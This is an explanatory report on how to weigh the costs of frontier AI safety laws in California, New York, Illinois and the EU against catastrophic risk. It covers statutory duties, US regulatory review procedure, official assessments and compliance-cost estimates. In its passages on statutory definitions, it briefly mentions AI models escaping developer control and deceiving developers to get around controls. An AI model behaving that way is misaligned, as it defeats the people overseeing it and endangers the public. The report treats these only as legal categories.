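# Weighing the Costs of AI Safety Regulation Against Catastrophic Risk Before Laws Take Effect

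## The obligations, the costs and the harms being compared

Frontier AI laws regulate the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted closely similar rules. Each jurisdiction requires a company to document how it manages catastrophic risk, report on its models, and quickly notify a public authority of serious incidents. None of the three American laws requires a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

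Suppose a legislature is considering such a law, which would cover perhaps ten companies. They would have to pay for staff, lawyers and possibly auditors, and some useful products might arrive later. In return, the public would get a somewhat lower chance of a disaster that might never have happened anyway. To judge whether that is worth the money, the legislators need to estimate the law's costs and benefits before it takes effect. Economists call such an estimate an *ex ante assessment*, and some governments require their agencies to produce one.

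### The duties in the four laws

California acted first among the states. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. The new act took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to any *frontier developer*, defined as anyone who trains or starts to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the act's obligations fall on *large* frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws.

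A large developer must publish a *safety framework*, its written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the security of the model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters), and the risks of using the model inside the company. The act leaves most of the substance to the developer, which must describe how it "approaches" each topic and then follow what it wrote. A developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalty as one that fails to file a report. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, and the act's civil penalty does not apply to them.

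New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a rather different bill but ended up close to California's law. The governor signed it on December 19, 2025, and signed a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The bill lost its third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Its compute and revenue thresholds match California's, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York, unlike California, exempts academic institutions. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a pro rata share of the funding for the office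 that administers the law.

Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with some duties starting a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and auditor may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor gets access to unredacted documents. The auditor then reports on whether the developer substantially complied and on the quality of its internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

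The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *Article 55*, a page in the online edition of the act published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives the core obligations. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and intrusion, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists a duty to notify the Commission that they have such a model. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the law presumes a model belongs in this class once its training passes 10²⁵ operations, and that the Commission can designate others.

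Article 55 is short, and the working details are in a Code of Practice, which companies may sign as a way to show they comply. Signatories adopt a framework and submit a report on each model before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists an initial incident report due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The compliance blog RiskTemplate (2026) puts the fines at up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, from August 2, 2026.

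| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Developers above 10²⁶ training operations; "large" above $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Providers above 10²⁵ operations (presumption), or by designation |
| **Documents** | Framework (large); report with each new model; quarterly summary of internal-use risks (large) | Same, plus disclosure statement every two years (large) | Same, plus yearly disclosure statement (large) | Evaluations and risk assessments; under the Code, a framework and a report before each release |
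| **Incident reports** | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days |
| **Outside audit** | None | None | Yearly (large) | None in Article 55 |
| **Top penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of global turnover or €15 million |
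| **Dates** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

A cost estimate depends about as much on the number of companies covered as on the list of duties. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter say they assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. Their statement, which opens the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, also warns that the 10²⁵ threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. If that happens, an assessment that multiplied a per-company cost by ten would be far too low, and much of the extra cost would fall on companies well behind the frontier, which probably account for little of the extra danger. The problem is less pressing in the United States, where the threshold is ten times higher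 and comes with a revenue test, but it remains, and California's act requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year.

Legislators also cannot rely on experience yet. California's first public summary of reported incidents is due on January 1, 2027, the same day the New York and Illinois acts take effect. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

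### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 defines *catastrophic risk* in numbers. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
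- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois use the same definition almost word for word.

This is a lower bar than the word "catastrophe" suggests. An incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody meets it, though one with 50 deaths and $900 million of damage falls short of both thresholds. The definition excludes falls in a company's share value, harm from information that people could have found elsewhere in much the same form, and harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents. It has no upper limit, so *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse, is in the same legal category as a bad industrial accident.

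The exact threshold for a catastrophe is a drafting choice. An earlier version of the RAISE bill, as printed by the New York State Senate, set it at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages. Halving the casualty figure raises the probability of a catastrophe, because more events count as one, and lowers the average harm per event. An analyst could easily make the mistake of taking the probability from one definition and the harm from another, such as pairing the chance of any incident with 51 casualties with the losses from a global pandemic. This mistake is harder to avoid with the EU's concept of systemic risk, because it has no numerical floor and includes effects on fundamental rights and on "society as a whole".

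The state laws separately define the *critical safety incident* that triggers a mandatory report. It is one of four things: unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, that leads to death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury; or a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test built to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Only the last can occur before anyone is hurt. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights but had not yet used them, the developer would not have to report it under these definitions. The EU Code does count the theft of weights as a serious incident, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Two laws that both require incident reporting can therefore give an authority quite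 different amounts of warning, and an assessor should not credit them with the same benefit.

### How economists weigh a rule

*Cost-benefit analysis* expresses all the gains and losses from a rule in money, whoever they fall on, and compares the totals. The difference is the *net benefit*. A rule that prevents $30 million of expected damage and costs $20 million has a net benefit of $10 million. Fines mostly cancel out because they transfer money from one party to another. When a company pays the state a $1 million penalty, the only net loss to society is the time lawyers spend on the case.

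Analysts measure a rule's costs and benefits against a *baseline*, which is what would happen without the rule. If a company already employs ten people on its safety framework and a new law makes it hire an eleventh, the law costs one salary, not eleven. The baseline matters a great deal for frontier AI because the California legislature found, in the opening section of SB 53, that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published frameworks. It also found that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently, so the law can make an immediate difference by improving that reporting.

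The costs and benefits of a law have to be measured against the same baseline. A supporter of SB 53 cannot say that it costs next to nothing because companies publish frameworks anyway, and then credit it with every harm those frameworks prevent. An opponent makes the same mistake in reverse by charging the law with the full cost of the frameworks but giving it no credit for the harms they prevent. Supporters can fairly reply that the baseline includes what companies would do in later years. A company can drop a voluntary promise when competition gets fierce, and a law that stops it from doing so has an effect even if nothing changes in the first year. But then the cost of keeping the promise in those later years also counts as a cost of the law.

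Earlier laws are also part of the baseline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state acts amount to a national standard in practice, because they are so similar and developers will offer their models in all three states. If that is right, developers would have had to meet most of Illinois's requirements anyway, and an assessment of the Illinois act should focus largely on its annual audit. Even this baseline is somewhat uncertain, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. An analyst in Illinois therefore has to guess what both Congress and companies will do.

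*Discounting* converts future sums into present ones, because money held today can earn a return. Damage of $100 million ten years from now counts as about $74 million today at a rate of 3% a year, and about $51 million at 7%. Compliance costs begin at once, whereas a catastrophe may be years off, so a higher rate tends to count against a safety rule, though the effect is small if the danger is close.

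To count deaths in dollars alongside other costs, analysts use the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), which is about $10 million in US practice. It is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. The VSL therefore reflects the value people place on reducing risk, not the price of a particular person's life. Whether it is still meaningful when thousands or millions of people might die together is disputed.

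Cost-benefit analysis is broader than two exercises that people sometimes confuse with it. *Cost-effectiveness analysis* looks for the cheapest way to reach a goal that is already settled. A legislature that had decided that outsiders must check every large developer's framework could use it to choose between private auditors and government inspectors, but not to judge whether the checking is worth paying for. A *budget estimate* covers only what a law costs the state. New York and Illinois both bill large developers for the cost of administration, so the net cost to the state could be near zero even though officials spend working hours on the law. The estimate also leaves out the companies' own costs.

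### The comparison

With these tools the legislature's question fits on one line. A rule passes the test if

$$p \times e \times H > C_{\text{direct}} + C_{\text{indirect}}$$

Here *p* is the baseline probability of a catastrophe in a given year, *e* is the rule's *effectiveness* (the share of that probability it removes), and *H* is the money value of the harm. The product of *p* and *e* is the *risk reduction*, measured in percentage points per year. The yearly costs are on the right. *Direct compliance cost* is what developers spend on staff time, outside services and fees to meet the rule, beyond the baseline. *Indirect cost* is everything the rule causes people to lose elsewhere, such as delayed products, forgone inventions or weaker competition.

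The formula's result depends heavily on the size of the harm, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an incident that does $1 billion of harm, the statutory threshold, and a law removes a tenth of that chance. That reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points, a benefit of $1 million a year. Spread over ten companies, this justifies spending $100,000 each, which would cover little of what a company has to pay engineers, lawyers and an auditor. If the harm were $1 trillion instead, the benefit would be $1 billion a year, and only very large indirect costs would outweigh it. Most of the disagreement about these laws is probably about how large the harm could be.

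The formula is also a simplification, because catastrophes come in different sizes and a rule may work better against some than others. The fuller version adds up the scenarios:

$$\sum_i p_i \times e_i \times H_i > C_{\text{direct}} + C_{\text{indirect}}$$

Using averages to estimate a law's benefit can produce a large error. Suppose there is a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion incident and a 0.01% yearly chance of a $1 trillion one, and a law prevents a fifth of the smaller incidents and none of the larger. Its true benefit is $2 million a year. An analyst using averages would find that the law prevents nearly 20% of all catastrophes and that the average catastrophe costs about $11 billion. The analyst would therefore estimate a yearly benefit of about $22 million, which is eleven times too high. Paperwork duties could plausibly have this pattern, catching careless mistakes but missing the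 worst cases. They could also have the reverse pattern if companies aim their frameworks at the most extreme dangers.

The left-hand side counts only averted catastrophes. The findings in SB 53 also mention public trust, accountability and competition, and an analyst who believes the law delivers these should add them as benefits.

Every term in the comparison is disputed. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so estimates of the baseline probability rest on models and expert judgement, and the experts disagree widely. Effectiveness is disputed because the duties mostly produce documents and because enforcement may be weak. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expects California to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and its attorney general's suspicions. The dispute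 over the value of the harm is about whether a figure based on small individual risks can be applied to mass death, and how much weight people not yet born should get. Direct cost is hard to verify because the companies hold the figures and may have reasons to overstate or understate them. Indirect cost depends on products and discoveries that would have existed without the law, which nobody can observe.

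## Who must assess an AI rule in advance, and what official assessments have counted

American legislatures can pass a law without estimating whether its benefits exceed its costs, but agencies writing regulations usually have to make that estimate. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are all statutes, so nobody had to make one before they passed, though an agency proposing the same duties might have spent a year on it.

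The difference arises because a president or governor can require an agency to produce an analysis before it uses the power a legislature has delegated to it, but a president can't require one from Congress. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the executive drafts most legislation, so officials assess bills as well as regulations, though lawmakers may rewrite a bill after its assessment.

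| | For a new statute | For a regulation |
|---|---|---|
| **US federal** | Budget estimate, plus an estimate of large costs to business for bills that committees approve | Cost-benefit analysis of major rules, which a White House office reviews |
| **California** | Committee analysis of costs to the state | Economic assessment, with a fuller one if effects exceed $50 million in a year |
| **New York** | Sponsor's memorandum with a line on fiscal effects | Regulatory impact statement |
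| **EU** | Impact assessment of Commission proposals with significant effects; later amendments only if Parliament or the Council chooses | Similar, where effects are significant |
| **UK** | Impact assessment of significant government bills | Similar |

A legislature therefore influences whether anyone does an assessment when it decides how much to leave to an agency. A small drafting change can make the difference, as it did in California's SB 53. In July 2025 the bill authorised the attorney general to update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025). In the final version, a state department only recommends changes and the legislature has to enact them, so future changes to the definition will be made by statute, with no economic assessment.

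### How a federal rule is made

If Congress told a federal agency to write reporting rules for frontier developers, the agency would first analyse the costs and benefits of its options. In *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* (2026), former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) official Janet McCabe explains that President Ronald Reagan made this a general requirement in 1981, and that President Bill Clinton replaced his order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which still governs federal rulemaking. According to McCabe, Clinton's order covers effects that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider". An averted AI catastrophe would seem to fit that description.

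The full analysis applies to rules that affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year. President Joe Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in Executive Order 14094, but President Donald Trump revoked that order, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*. A frontier AI rule could easily fall below either threshold. If ten companies each spent $2 million a year on compliance, the direct cost would be $20 million. But benefits count towards the threshold too, so an agency that claimed its rule would prevent $150 million of expected harm would have to do the full analysis. A rule below the threshold can still go to the White House for review if it raises novel policy questions, as a frontier AI rule surely would.

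That review is the second stage. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which has about 50 staff, checks the analysis, collects objections from other parts of the government and negotiates changes with the agency. It rarely formally refuses a rule. Susan Dudley, who once led the office, found that agencies withdrew about 6% of rules during review and OIRA returned under 1%.

The agency then publishes its proposal for public comment, which lets the companies dispute its cost figures. When the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined 51 rules in 2012, it found that agencies had changed the text of 31, most often in response to comments. The final version of a significant rule goes back to OIRA before it takes effect.

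The last stage is court, where opponents challenge nearly all major rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious". For a cost-benefit analysis, this mostly means that the agency must give a reason for each choice. An agency would struggle to defend setting the value of a statistical life at $1 million or $30 million. But if it picks one of several respectable discount rates and explains why, the court will usually accept the choice, even if the judge would have preferred another. Courts have also let agencies leave some benefits unquantified. The government normally wins about 70% of challenges to its rules, most of which concern procedure or legal authority more than economics.

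Some judges have examined agencies' assessments more closely. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on how shareholders nominate directors, because the commission had assessed its economic effects poorly. The statute required the commission to consider efficiency, competition and capital formation, which gave the judges a standard for reviewing the assessment. Similar wording in a frontier AI statute would let companies challenge rules on the same grounds.

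### The instructions now in force

Executive Order 12866 has survived the change of president. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, thought early in Trump's second term that he intended to keep it. In November 2026, two analysts at the Tax Law Center were still arguing that tax and transfer rules should be exempt from OIRA's requirement (Speck, 2026, *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*).

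The detailed instructions are in Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), of which OIRA is part, and they have changed twice. The Biden administration rewrote the 2003 edition in November 2023. The new edition applied to proposed rules from March 2024 until OMB rescinded it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, an article in a Cambridge journal. Trump's Executive Order 14192 (White House, 2025) reinstated the edition of September 17, 2003, which agencies must now use. Dudley called the reversal "the right thing to do" in E&E News' *Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*. Critics of the 2023 edition saw it as tilted towards regulation, and The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) agrees that its changes generally gave rules more support.

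For AI, the choice of edition matters in two ways, and the first is the discount rate. The 2003 edition uses 3% and 7%. According to the National Law Review's summary, the 2023 edition dropped the 7% rate and started at 2%, falling to 1.1% for effects in the late 2100s. The rate matters most for distant dangers. Harm of $1 trillion fifty years from now is worth about $372 billion today at 2% and $34 billion at 7%. The 2003 edition does let an agency supplement its main estimate with one that uses a lower rate for effects on later generations.

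The other is geography. Under the 2003 edition, agencies should focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so if an AI-assisted pandemic killed people evenly around the world, the main estimate would leave out about 96% of the deaths. The domestic deaths alone could still be numerous enough to justify a rule, but the estimated value of the harm averted would be much lower.

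Executive Order 14192 went further than restoring old guidance. It requires an agency to identify ten existing rules for repeal for each new one, with savings that more than offset the new rule's costs. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that this effectively replaces the benefit-cost test with a comparison of costs against cost savings. That seems right about the incentive. If the rule that costs ten companies $20 million a year prevented $1 billion of expected harm, it would easily pass under Clinton's order. Under the ten-for-one order, the $1 billion would not count toward the required savings, and the agency would have to find more than $20 million elsewhere. The order exempts rules on national security and homeland security functions, so a rule about AI-assisted weapons might be exempt.

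The Department of Transportation added both requirements to its own procedures in a rule effective May 27, 2026. Its staff must identify ten existing burdens for each significant new regulation. They must also provide a cost-benefit analysis or a reasoned finding that the safety need makes one unnecessary, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). They may adopt a rule that fails the analysis if they explain why it is still warranted, an exception that an agency facing a rare and terrible risk would probably want.

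The EPA, by contrast, said in January 2026 that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting ozone and fine particle pollution, though it will still count the tons of pollution removed. It argued that the dollar figures had conveyed more certainty than they deserved, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026). McCabe objects that this leaves officials with no clear way to compare health benefits with the costs to industry. Her objection applies with more force to AI. Researchers have studied the effects of dirty air for decades, and an official who considers those figures too uncertain to publish is unlikely to accept an estimate of the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic. Mondaq's article notes, however, that these analyses are separate from the duties that Congress writes into law. If a statute orders an agency to collect incident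 reports, the agency must do so whatever the result of the analysis.

### Could the review block a frontier AI rule?

One argument is that cost-benefit analysis could be biased against AI safety rules. Regulatory analysts count the gains from AI that a rule would prevent as *costs*, and the dangers it would reduce as *benefits*. They can estimate the value of delayed products from market forecasts, but they have no track record from which to estimate the risk of catastrophe. The analysis would then be biased against the rule at every stage, from the agency's own economists to the judge, and officials who disliked the rule for other reasons could cite the numbers.

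The record of federal rulemaking makes this look unlikely, mainly because the analyses influence decisions less than the procedure suggests. Cecot and Hahn (2020) examined 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that only 37 had figures for at least some costs and some benefits. Hahn and Tetlock (2008) reviewed earlier evidence and concluded that analysis rarely if ever determines an agency's decision. Staff often write the analysis after they have settled on the rule. OIRA has limited time to improve the analyses it receives, and when the president and his advisers want a rule, they usually overrule the office's economists.

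OIRA has the most influence over narrow, technical rules backed by good analyses, where it can argue for a somewhat looser or tighter standard. A duty to publish a safety framework leaves it little to adjust, but it has more room with a reporting deadline or a compute threshold. It could plausibly press for California's 15 days over New York's 72 hours, for example. It can also press an agency on how much cost is reasonable, even when the analysis is thin. Weakening a rule in this way seems a more realistic danger than blocking it.

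This reassurance has gaps. An agency might drop a rule early because its own economists expect a poor result, and outsiders would never hear of it. The belief that courts seldom examine the economics closely rests more on the impressions of administrative lawyers than on a count of cases. Courts may also be getting stricter. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Chevron* is formally separate from the "arbitrary and capricious" test, but before the ruling experts disagreed about whether ending it would make judges less deferential under that test too.

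Administrations also differ a lot. Under George W. Bush, OIRA returned 14 rules with public letters in 2001 and four in 2002. By one count, agencies in Trump's first term had lost nearly 90% of their court cases as of July 2019. The analysis for one proposal from that period, to relax emissions rules for cars, predicted that cheaper cars would lead to fewer cars on the road. Bad economics can evidently pass OIRA review when the White House wants the result, although the courts never ruled on that proposal.

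The changes since 2024 have probably made a federal frontier AI rule harder to issue, though for reasons that have little to do with weighing benefits. Besides the ten-for-one order, a February 2025 order subjected independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission to OIRA review, which they had previously avoided. Trump's first-term cap, which required two repeals for each new rule, was fairly loose. Three of the five agencies that the Government Accountability Office examined said it had not forced them to postpone any rules, although the Coast Guard put aside 13 projects. But ten repeals are harder to find than two, and a new AI office would have no old rules of its own to repeal.

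The cap limits new rules but not repeals. According to the Cato Institute, another 2025 order directs agencies to repeal rules they judge unlawful and to skip the usual procedures, including cost-benefit analysis, when they do so, and an October 2025 OMB memo reinforces it. If a future agency issued a frontier AI rule and its later leaders decided that the statute didn't support it, they could try to repeal it without estimating how much protection the public would lose.

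### New York's power to write regulations

New York is the most likely place for the first official American assessment of frontier AI reporting duties. The RAISE Act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) issue regulations, including "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. State law normally requires an agency proposing a regulation to publish an impact statement covering the need for the rule, its benefits, the costs to companies and government, the paperwork and the alternatives. An agency that can't fully state the costs must give its best estimate and explain what is missing. Agencies do not have to state the benefits in dollars.

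A DFS proposal on "buy now, pay later" lenders shows the usual timetable. The department posted a draft on February 23, 2026, took early comments until March 5, and planned to take comments for 60 more days once the proposal appeared in the State Register, according to PYMNTS's *New York Seeks Public Comment on Proposed BNPL Regulations*. The RAISE office may not have got that far. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a guide for developers written after November 17, describes a registration portal and DFS guidance on quarterly filings but mentions no proposed regulation or impact statement. The guide is short and could have missed an early draft, but for now the office seems to be working from the statute and its own guidance.

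Concern about costs had already shaped the act without any such estimate. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she objected in her memorandum that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then moved the text closer to California's. A vague duty can cost more than a clear one, because companies pay lawyers to guess at its meaning and then do extra work to be safe. An impact statement might have shown how much more it would have cost here.

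The state budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report. A separate research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will help review the companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Since large developers will reimburse the state for administering the act, an assessor who added the $10.4 million to the companies' total costs could count some of that money twice.

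### What official assessments have counted

The European Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The Commission compared five options, from a voluntary label to binding requirements for every AI system, and chose option "3+", a law focused on high-risk uses with voluntary codes of conduct for other systems. It estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system priced at around €170,000. It described the benefits, mainly fewer threats to safety and fundamental rights, without putting figures on them.

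Those figures, whatever their quality, have almost no bearing on frontier models. The 2021 proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Parliament and the Council added them during negotiations that ended in December 2023, after ChatGPT had changed the debate. The Commission had assessed rules for products such as recruitment software and medical devices, and it did not quantify the risk of a catastrophe caused by a general-purpose model. Any assessment of a proposal can miss the most important amendments because they may be added after it is finished. Parliament and the Council decide for themselves whether to assess their own amendments.

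The British government commissioned its own study, Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023). The consultancy compared a baseline of no further AI-specific rules with two alternatives: a central AI regulator, or existing regulators adapting the rules for their own sectors. Its model estimated how bans on some products, compliance costs, investor uncertainty and changes in customer trust would affect the value of the AI market. It also covered costs to the government and to ordinary firms that build AI for their own use.

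In this model, bans damaged the market far more than any other regulatory measure. That is mildly reassuring about the American frontier laws, none of which bans a product. Frontier Economics also found that regulation might recover some of its cost if it made customers trust AI more, though it called the evidence limited. It warned that the total might be too low because the model left out research and development in the UK, productivity losses in the wider economy, and the knock-on effects on other industries that use AI.

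Even the size of the market was uncertain. Frontier Economics cited one estimate of global AI software revenue of $14.7 billion in 2019 and another of total AI spending of $50 billion in 2020. The estimates differ partly because they define the market differently, since much AI comes bundled into other software. A predicted 1% loss of market value would be $147 million using the first figure and $500 million using the second.

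Frontier Economics said it was not yet possible to quantify the benefits of preventing harm, so it discussed them in prose. Its leading examples were social manipulation and discrimination, and it mentioned the risk of an extreme disaster in a footnote citing Elon Musk's 2017 warning about "existential risk". It advised readers to consider the numbers and the prose together and warned that it would be tempting to look only at the numbers. That is sensible advice, but it gives a minister no way to weigh unquantified benefits against costs in pounds.

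California's legislative appropriations committees estimate only a bill's effect on the budget. For SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported that the Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards on eight staff and outside consultants. Planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute would cost about $2.5 million more. The committee also noted that a courtroom costs about $1,000 an hour to run. It did not estimate what developers would spend or how much harm the bill might avert.

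These numbers were out of date by the final vote. The August version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030 and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. Amendments on September 5 moved incident reporting from the attorney general to the Office of Emergency Services, and the final act dropped the audits and cut the top penalty. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) still repeated the Justice Department's estimate, including its cost for reviewing incident reports. The sums were so small that the outdated figures probably didn't change anyone's vote.

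The floor analysis said that someone might use a frontier model to engineer a new pandemic. It summarised the statutory definition of catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, leaving out the reference to serious injuries. It didn't estimate how likely either was, or how much the bill would reduce the chance. It also reported supporters' argument that the requirements were minimal compared with what companies already did voluntarily, but gave no figure for companies' existing spending.

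SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had gone through the same appropriations process, which focused on public spending. The bill would have created a state board for frontier models, required outside audits and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Its likely effects on companies and public safety were therefore much larger than SB 53's, but the committees did not have to assess most of them. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out large models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. According to the floor analysis of SB 53, he also wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence. An estimate of the bill's costs and benefits might have supplied some of that evidence or shown that little existed.

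California requires more of its agencies. Its privacy regulator had to produce a full economic assessment for rules on automated decisions. At the federal level, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated the paperwork burden of a reporting rule it proposed for AI developers in 2024. Both assessments include cost figures, which no legislature produced for a frontier AI law.

The EU's most recent analysis covered mainly savings. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws that included postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It argued that the changes were targeted and technical, and published a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment. It estimated that the digital package would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The proposal left the core duties for systemic-risk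 models in place, so the Commission had little reason to include a frontier catastrophe in its estimate. But the €5 billion figure doesn't subtract any harm that the postponed safety requirements would have prevented in the meantime.

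## Direct compliance costs

Direct compliance cost is the easiest part of the comparison to estimate, because most of it is people's time, and time has a market price. Analysts usually work it out with some version of this formula:

$$C_{\text{direct}} = N \times (h \times w + F - b)$$

Here *N* is the number of companies the rule covers, *h* is the hours each spends on it in a year, and *w* is the cost of an hour of staff time. *F* is what each company pays to outsiders, such as auditors, law firms and government offices that charge fees, and *b* is the company's baseline spending on the same work. Writing a safety framework takes longer than updating it, so a careful estimate has one figure for the first year and another for later years.

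Any of these inputs can be wrong by a factor of two or more. Estimates of the hours often come from a few interviews or an official's guess. The hourly cost depends on whether a clerk, a lawyer or a research scientist does the work. The errors also multiply, so an analyst who assumes half the true hours and half the true hourly cost gets a quarter of the true staff cost.

### Quarterly reports to the Commerce Department

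The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, estimated the cost of complying with duties much like those in the new state laws. In September 2024 it proposed that companies report every quarter on their largest AI projects (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal covered anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold SB 53 now uses, and anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster.

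Each quarter, a company would have emailed the bureau a list of the training runs and clusters it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about the company's training work, its protection of model weights and the results of its safety tests. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.

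BIS estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies, and that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. It didn't convert the hours into dollars. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours, or about two months of one person's time. At $100 an hour, that is about $33,000 per company and $500,000 in total. Senior staff at AI companies can cost twice as much, which would bring the total to $1 million.

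Trade associations said the hours were far too low. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) wrote that the estimate "vastly underestimates" the work. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) reported that its members found quarterly reporting of this kind "considerably more time-intensive than estimated". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) explained that a company would need input from the teams that run its computers, build its models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing, and from the lawyers who support them. If five teams shared 333 hours over four reports, each would have about 17 hours per report, which seems short for answering detailed questions about security and testing.

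However, none of the three associations gave its own estimate. All three had a reason to stress the burden, because they wanted less frequent reports, and they could have asked their members how many hours reporting would take. The only dollar figure came from Peko Wan, co-chief executive of the crypto payments company Pundi X, who estimated staff costs of $570,000 to $815,500 a year, according to PYMNTS's *Proposed Commerce Dept AI Rule Could Hike Costs for Small Businesses*. Her company was unlikely to be anywhere near the thresholds, and BIS expected the rule to cover only well-resourced technology companies. If her upper figure were right for all 15, the total would be $12.2 million a year. That is about 24 times the cost based on the bureau's estimate of hours at $100 an hour, but about an eighth of the $100 million at which a federal rule needs a full cost-benefit analysis.

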